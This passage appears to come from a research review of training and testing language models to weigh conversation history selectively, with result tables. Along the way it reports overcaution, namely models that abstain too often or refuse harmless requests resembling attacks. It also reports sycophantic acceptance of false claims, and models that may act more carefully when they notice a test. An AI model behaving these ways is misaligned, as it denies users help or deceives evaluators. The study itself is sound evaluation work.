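Wan and colleagues studied how agents imitate their own earlier replies. Their Context Preference Learning keeps some of the history and relies on the observation that an agent repeats itself less when it sees less of its history.

At a given point in a task, the agent proposes one action after seeing as much of its history as possible and another after seeing only the last six exchanges. If the actions differ, the software records the one from the shorter history as better, without checking which would have worked. The agent then carries out the action from the longer history, which leads it into the kinds of loop it needs to learn to leave.

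Preference training uses these pairs to reduce

loss = −log σ(β × [log (P(s) / P₀(s)) − log (P(l) / P₀(l))])

where s is the action from the shorter history and l the one from the longer history. P and P₀ are the probabilities that the new and the original model assign to an action, both after the last six exchanges. σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the function that turns log-odds into probabilities, and β controls how strongly the preference counts. The loss falls as the model comes to favour s over l more than it did originally.

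The researchers collected 1,000 pairs in each of eight simulated environments, including a maze, an online shop and several puzzles, and tested the agents in the same environments.

| Model | History in use | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Long | 54.4 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | Cut regularly to the latest exchange | 68.9 | 72.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Long | 48.3 | 47.9 |
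| Llama 3.1 8B | Cut regularly to the latest exchange | 59.2 | 59.8 |

Training helped Qwen and made almost no difference to Llama. For both models, cutting the history alone helped far more than training alone. The training examples contained only the last six exchanges, which may be why training did so little for agents with a long history. Training did not change Qwen's scores on two tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

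A shorter history does not always lead to better actions. When Wan and colleagues trained Qwen to prefer actions based on one exchange over actions based on six, its score with regular cutting reached only 70.3. In 9 of 50 household tasks, the untrained agent's success rate was at least 30 points higher when it could see up to twelve exchanges than when it saw the last six. An agent searching a house, for example, has to remember where it has already looked.

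### Rewards for waiting

All these methods deal with a bad history that already exists. A model can also avoid creating one by waiting until it has enough information to answer.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) reward models for this in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*. Their method, RLAAR, also splits problems into pieces. In about nine out of ten training conversations, the user eventually supplies every piece, and the model gets a reward of 1 if its last answer is correct. In the others, the software withholds some pieces, and the model gets the reward only if its last reply contains the word "Abstain". Training starts with complete problems and moves to longer conversations as the model improves.

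Before training, Qwen3 8B kept 62.6% of its single-message accuracy when the pieces of a task came one at a time. After training, it kept 75.1%. When information was missing, it recognised this 73.4% of the time, up from 33.5%.

The balance between the two rewards matters a great deal. Li and colleagues varied it with the smaller Qwen3 1.7B.

| Training conversations with missing pieces | Single-message accuracy kept in conversations | Missing information recognised |
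|---|---|---|
| No training | 58.8% | 23.0% |
| 0% | 64.3% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 62.6% | 72.8% |
| 50% | 27.4% | 92.8% |

With 50%, the model abstained so often that it solved few problems even when it had all the information. The researchers explain that abstaining is much easier to learn than solving the problem. *Found in Conversation* similarly reports that supervised fine-tuning taught models to ask for missing details but made them hold back too often. Further training then matched their final answers to the ones they gave when all the information came in one message. In five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, multi-turn accuracy in mathematics reached 92 to 100% of the single-message level.

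Waiting can't help if the user's first message looks complete but contains a wrong number that the user corrects later. The model has to answer and then change its answer, a case that single-turn anchors also cover. In one comparison on Qwen2.5 7B, the two approaches worked together. The model kept 76.4% of its single-message accuracy with RLAAR, 74.4% with anchors, and 77.3% with anchors and an instruction to abstain when information was missing.

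### Who decides what to leave out

| Method | What guides the training | What someone must know or decide |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency training | The reply to the clean prompt, or the activations on it | Which material is irrelevant |
| Single-turn anchors | The original model's probabilities on the merged prompt, usually with an answer key | Which of the user's facts are correct |
| MAIGO | The model's probabilities without its earlier replies | Whether the user's messages are reliable |
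| Context Preference Learning | The action chosen from a shorter history | How much history the task needs |
| RLAAR | An answer key, and a reward for abstaining | Whether information is missing |

Except in RLAAR, the training target is the model's own answer, which may be wrong. If a model miscalculates the volume of a cone in a fresh conversation, training it to match that answer makes the mistake more consistent. Irpan and colleagues warn that their method could similarly make a model consistently unsafe, so they removed harmful requests that the model already answered when asked plainly. An answer key catches such errors, but many questions people ask a chat model don't have one.

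Choosing what to leave out is harder in a real conversation than in these experiments. In the tests with split instructions, everything the user says is true and relevant, so deleting the assistant's replies removes only the model's own mistakes. In the gravel conversation, no rule that simple removes the wrong formula and keeps the request for litres. Training on the reply produced after applying such a rule would teach the model the rule's mistakes.

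Developers can avoid this problem by planting the error themselves, as in the previous section. They then know what to remove and can keep everything else, including the litres. The model still has to learn to recognise errors that nobody has marked. Irpan and colleagues point out that it might instead learn to ignore too much, and their tests were not thorough enough to rule this out.

Even a well-chosen clean prompt leaves out the wrong formula, so the model's reply to it can't correct the user. A developer who wants the model to point out the mistake has to add the correction to the target.

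## How to test that a model discounts selectively

Many of the training trials above mainly measured resistance to bad histories. A model can score well on such a test through better judgement or by ignoring the whole history, including the request for litres and the nut allergy.

### Harm and benefit

Two measures, both relative to the no-history baseline, can tell these apart:

harm = baseline accuracy − accuracy with a bad history

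benefit = accuracy with a good history − baseline accuracy

Suppose developers try two ways of training the same model, with these invented results in per cent:

| | No history | Bad history | Good history | Harm | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70 | 45 | 85 | 25 | 15 |
| After training A | 70 | 68 | 71 | 2 | 1 |
| After training B | 70 | 66 | 84 | 4 | 14 |

Only B teaches the model to discount selectively. It removes most of the harm from bad histories and keeps nearly all the benefit of good ones, whereas after A the history has almost no effect on the model's answers. A test with only bad histories would still rank A first. If nine out of ten histories are good, average accuracy is 81% before training, 71% after A and 82% after B, so users would be better off with the untrained model than with A. A beats B only if fewer than about 13% of histories are good.

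The difference in resistance, 68 versus 66, might be due to chance, because with 1,000 questions per condition each score has a margin of error of about 3 points. The difference between 71 and 84 is too large for that margin to explain.

Benefit is a useful measure when the model could attempt the question without the history, as with a correct hint or an earlier calculation. It doesn't work for information that only the user has. The baseline question about the cake already includes the allergy, so a model can at best match the baseline in the conversation. In these cases the evaluator should report the loss, which is baseline accuracy minus accuracy in the conversation. A model that ignores its history will have a large loss.

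### Balanced persuasion training

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained models both to keep right answers and to accept valid corrections. They created the data by having two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, discuss trivia questions. The speaker argued with logic, emotion or claims of credibility, and the listener had instructions to accept or resist. The researchers generated a separate reply for each instruction, so every question produced a tree of possible conversations up to four turns long.

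They then scored every reply in the tree:

score = 1 if the reply's answer is right, otherwise 0, plus the scores of all direct responses to it

A reply that only expressed disagreement could score well if it led to right answers later. The researchers paired alternative replies to the same message and used preference training to favour the higher-scoring one. Examples of resisting outnumbered examples of accepting, so they discarded some examples of resisting to balance the two.

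The table shows accuracy on new conversations. In half of them, the other speaker argues against a right answer, and in the other half they offer a valid correction.

| Model | Training | Right answer challenged | Valid correction offered | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | None | 25.3% | 65.6% | 45.4% |
| Mistral 7B | Resist only | 64.7% | 22.4% | 43.6% |
| Mistral 7B | Balanced | 53.0% | 59.2% | 56.1% |
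| Llama 3.1 70B | None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Resist-only training helped Mistral keep its right answers, but it was then correct in only 22.4% of the cases where it should have accepted a correction. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern, scoring 19.4% on those cases. Balanced training produced the best average in all three models, and data from the small models also improved the large one.

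On a separate test of misinformation, the 70B model adopted false claims 15% of the time after resist-only training and 23% after balanced training, so measuring only resistance would have favoured resist-only training, the worse method. Another test asked the model whether it was sure of its answer. Without training, accuracy fell from 73% to 40% after the question. With resist-only training, it fell only from 43.9% to 43.5%, but it was already low because some training runs had taught the model to refuse to answer. Reporting only the drop would have made this method look nearly perfect. The balanced model scored 73% both before and after the question.

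Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined what determined whether the balanced 8B model changed its answer. The probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the proposed one predicted its choice about 96% of the time, while the speakers' apparent confidence made no significant difference. This is a sensible way to discount, but it depends on the model's prior knowledge, so a true correction to which the model gives a low probability would probably fail.

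### Results since 2024

Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, extended the comparison to three rounds of persuasion, with questions about professional knowledge and about safety. Each message stated that another answer was correct, usually followed by an appeal to evidence, authority or emotion. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Training | Knowledge: right answers abandoned | Knowledge: corrections accepted | Safety: right answers abandoned | Safety: corrections accepted |
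|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 99% | 94% | 72% |
| Resist only | 7% | 14% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Balanced | 74% | 89% | 14% | 70% |

Balanced training worked very well on the safety questions, but on the knowledge questions the model still gave up about three quarters of its right answers. The model probably had a better basis for its safety answers, since it got 72% of those questions right before any persuasion, compared with 37% of the knowledge questions.

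*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested how models respond to corrections on 1,000 questions they had first answered wrongly. The user suggested the right answer but said they weren't sure. Models fine-tuned against sycophancy accepted 27 to 47% of these corrections, while models trained with the paper's reinforcement learning method accepted 65 to 80%.

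Including both kinds of example doesn't guarantee a balance. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, used preference training on four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Training Llama 3.1 8B to withstand pressure on fact-checking questions reduced unjustified changes of answer by 33 points, but also reduced justified ones by about 50. Training on both objectives together failed to improve both in 7 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. Qwen3 8B, which had already resisted pressure well, gave in more often after training against pressure on all four datasets.

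### Over-discounting without any special training

Released models can already discount too much. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) suggested answers to frontier models that contradicted the models' own, and half of the suggestions were right. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the suggestions from the user and 27% of those from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook or a tool. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%.

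Half of the suggestions were right, so a model that accepted only those would have adopted 50%. Opus 5 rejected nearly half of the valid suggestions from a trustworthy source, even if every suggestion it adopted was right. Sonnet 5 accepted at least 96% of the wrong ones, even if it also accepted every right one. Opus 5's rejections are partly excusable, because the prompt only described the source as trustworthy and the model couldn't check. Still, a test of resistance to users would have shown Opus 5's strength and missed its rejection of valid suggestions.

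System messages that warned against agreeing with the user also made models less willing to accept trustworthy sources. The two effects were closely correlated, at 0.87 in the frontier models.

*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) reports a similar trade-off in 23 open models of 14 to 70 billion parameters. Hussain and Nielbo told each model that a group of other models agreed on a different answer, which was sometimes right. With the strongest published instruction for resisting such pressure, models kept 7.9 points more of their right answers on general knowledge questions but accepted 15.3 points fewer valid corrections. An instruction to decide purely on the merits did no better, as models kept 4.9 points more of their right answers but accepted 10.7 points fewer valid corrections.

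Reasoning before answering was the exception in subjects such as mathematics and physics, where a model can work out the answer. It raised resistance by 7.2 points and acceptance of corrections by 9.6. It had no measurable effect on either in subjects that depend on recall. Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects into these two kinds after seeing the overall pattern, but an independent rater later sorted 56 of the 57 the same way. They argue convincingly that an instruction can make a model lean towards its own answer or the group's, but only a separate check can show which is right.

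### What a full test set needs

As in training, planting only wrong claims lets a model succeed by contradicting the history. If good claims always come from users and bad ones from the assistant, it can go by the role marker. Each conversation therefore needs a twin that differs in one respect:

| What differs | Versions to compare |
|---|---|
| Truth | The user gives the cone's fraction as a third, or as a half |
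| Source | The fraction comes from the user, or from an earlier assistant reply |
| Repetition | The formula appears once, three times or ten times |
| Need for an old fact after a change of topic | The final question repeats the height of the pile, or relies on the height given before the packing list |
| Standing instructions | The request for litres still holds, or the user has withdrawn it |
| Resemblance to an attack | A conversation about quarry blasting leads to a question about how long workers should stay clear, or about getting explosives without a licence |

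The evaluator should test every combination of whether a claim is true, who made it, and how often it was repeated, because a model might reject a false claim that a user makes once but accept one that it has made ten times itself. Ma and colleagues found that even how the source is described matters. Qwen3 8B corrected 54% of its wrong answers when a supporting note was presented as a reference, but only 40% when the same note was presented as the user's own opinion.

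The questions also need to be hard enough for a good history to help. If a model always calculates the volume of a cone correctly, a good history can't raise its score, so the measured benefit will be zero however well the model uses the history. Some histories should therefore contain a result that is hard to work out again. The result should be correct in one twin and contain a mistake that a careful model could find in the other.

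### What existing benchmarks cover

*When History Helps and Hurts* (Sun, Gu and colleagues, 2026) has the closest design. It tested 13 models on conversations about video and audio clips. In one task, the user asks a question about one clip and then wants the same question answered for a new clip, so the model has to keep the question and drop the old answer. In the other, the user asks a new question about an earlier clip while a different clip is in view.

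The test conversations come in pairs that share a question, target clip and right answer, but one conversation in each pair contains a stronger distraction. In conversations with five user turns, median accuracy on the first task was 79.5% when the earlier answer was still right and 48.5% when it wasn't. On the second task, median accuracy fell from 78.9% to 19.9% when a clip suggested a plausible wrong answer. Sun and colleagues found no such pairs in the eight earlier multi-turn benchmarks they compared.

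*Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) tests how models handle harmless requests that resemble attacks. It starts with 398 suspicious questions that have innocent purposes. For example, a user asks how to impersonate a celebrity online and later explains that they are taking a marketing course. The 14 models' first replies covered 11 to 38% of the harmless information the user needed. Over the full conversation, coverage reached 37 to 75% when the user explained the purpose, compared with 15 to 50% when the user only objected, rephrased or stalled.

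These totals combine several replies, so some of the gain comes from having more chances to answer. The average harmfulness of the worst reply in each conversation also rose, from 1.5 to 2.1 on a scale of 1 to 5 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 1.5 to 3.9 for Qwen3-Next 80B.

*TRACE* (2026) describes a way to make more such items. It takes harmless requests on sensitive subjects and adds up to three earlier exchanges that gradually build towards them, as an attack would. The paper uses the resulting conversations as training data, together with real attacks, to keep its defence from refusing too much.

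*Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) tests how models handle standing instructions, using 209 tasks based on failures of a large Chinese chatbot. The model must track which instructions currently apply despite long dialogues, irrelevant changes of topic and loosely worded requirements.

| Need | Existing tests | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Matched good and bad histories | Sun and colleagues | False claims by users |
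| User and assistant sources | Nam and colleagues | Mostly good histories |
| Varied repetition | Nam and colleagues, Hussain and Nielbo | Repetition of correct claims |
| Changes of topic | Sinha and colleagues, *Hy-MultiTurn* | The same change with and without a needed fact |
| Standing instructions | *Hy-MultiTurn*, Varshney and Yadav | A false claim in the same conversation |
| Harmless requests that resemble attacks | Zheng and colleagues | A harmful request after the same history |

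None of these tests covers the whole list. For instance, the conversations that Sinha and colleagues joined together never require the model to use an old fact when the topic changes. Pulipaka and colleagues' rule about new evidence can't be used to rank models, because none of the eight models broke it.

### Unnatural turns and simulated users

Planted turns may not look like real ones. Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes recognised text it hadn't written, and a model that notices a test may behave more carefully than usual. Tan and colleagues used a model to write most of their persuasive messages, and they acknowledge that they did not systematically check whether the messages sounded natural. Zheng and colleagues asked people to rate 425 simulated user messages, and a majority of raters found 82% of them natural.

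Sun and colleagues let each model write its own side of the conversation instead of using forged replies. This is more realistic, but the histories differ between models, and changing an early clip also changes the replies that follow. A good compromise is to run the test with both kinds of replies and check whether they rank the models in the same order.

Test results can also depend on which model simulates the user. When Pulipaka and colleagues tried three different models as the user, the rates of sycophancy stayed about the same, but more capable simulators exposed more replies that ignored or distorted the user's feelings. Repeating a test with the same simulator changed the sycophancy rates by 3 to 5 points. That variation would hide a difference as small as the one between training A and training B.

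### Short replies and lucky guesses

A limit on reply length can reverse a result. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, had users object to small models' answers without giving a reason. If a is the accuracy before the objection, c the share of wrong answers that the model corrects and k the share of right answers that it abandons, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × k

The objection raises accuracy if the model's starting accuracy, a, is below c/(c + k), where c is the share of wrong answers it corrects and k is the share of right answers it abandons. With a limit of 96 tokens, Qwen3 4B corrected 12% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8% of its right ones, and its accuracy fell by 1.3 points. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43% and abandoned 14%. Its accuracy rose by 5.7 points because its starting accuracy of 66% was well below the new break-even point of 76%.

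Another model, OLMo 2 7B, never changed an answer when it had to reply immediately with a letter, but it switched away from 20% of its right answers when it could write before answering. A test that allowed only immediate replies would have found no harm.

Guessing distorts the results too. A model that guessed the right option has no reason to keep it when challenged, yet most tests count switching as a failure. On general knowledge questions, Hussain and Nielbo's models abandoned 23% of their right answers when a group unanimously gave a wrong one. The figure was 15% for right answers that the models had already kept after hearing one wrong answer, which were less likely to be guesses. Repeating each question without a history, as Huang and Zhang did, would distinguish known answers from lucky guesses more directly.

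### Judges who read the same history

If a model grades the replies, the history may mislead it too. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that casual, confident objections were especially effective at getting models to change their answers. A judge may be little protected by the fact that the user isn't addressing it. When Shapira and colleagues told models that only a private grader, not the user, would see their answers, the user's false claim influenced them about as much as before.

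A judge's agreement with people is some evidence that it is accurate, but not proof. The judge used by Pulipaka and colleagues agreed with human labels about as well as people agreed with each other, but the people had read the same persuasive conversations, which could have biased both.

Software should compare the final answer with a key wherever possible, and a separate check should cover the litres. Sun and colleagues used a model as a judge only for answers that their fixed rules had rejected, and did not tell it which model or condition had produced each answer. An evaluator can also attach the same reply to a good and a bad history. If the reply should earn the same score in both cases but doesn't, the history has influenced the judge.

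### Small models as stand-ins

Most of the training results come from models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger models may fail in the opposite way, by rejecting valid corrections. In Tan and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B accepted 99% of valid corrections on knowledge questions and 72% on safety questions, while GPT-4o accepted 85% on knowledge and 26% on safety. GPT-4o also kept far more of its right answers, so training that makes the small model accept fewer corrections could make the stronger one reject too many valid ones.

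Among the 23 models Hussain and Nielbo tested, the number of parameters in use had almost no correlation with how often a model gave in to a wrong group, while more accurate models gave in less. Because size alone is a poor predictor of this behavior, developers should measure harm and benefit again on the model they plan to release and adjust the mix of training examples based on its errors.
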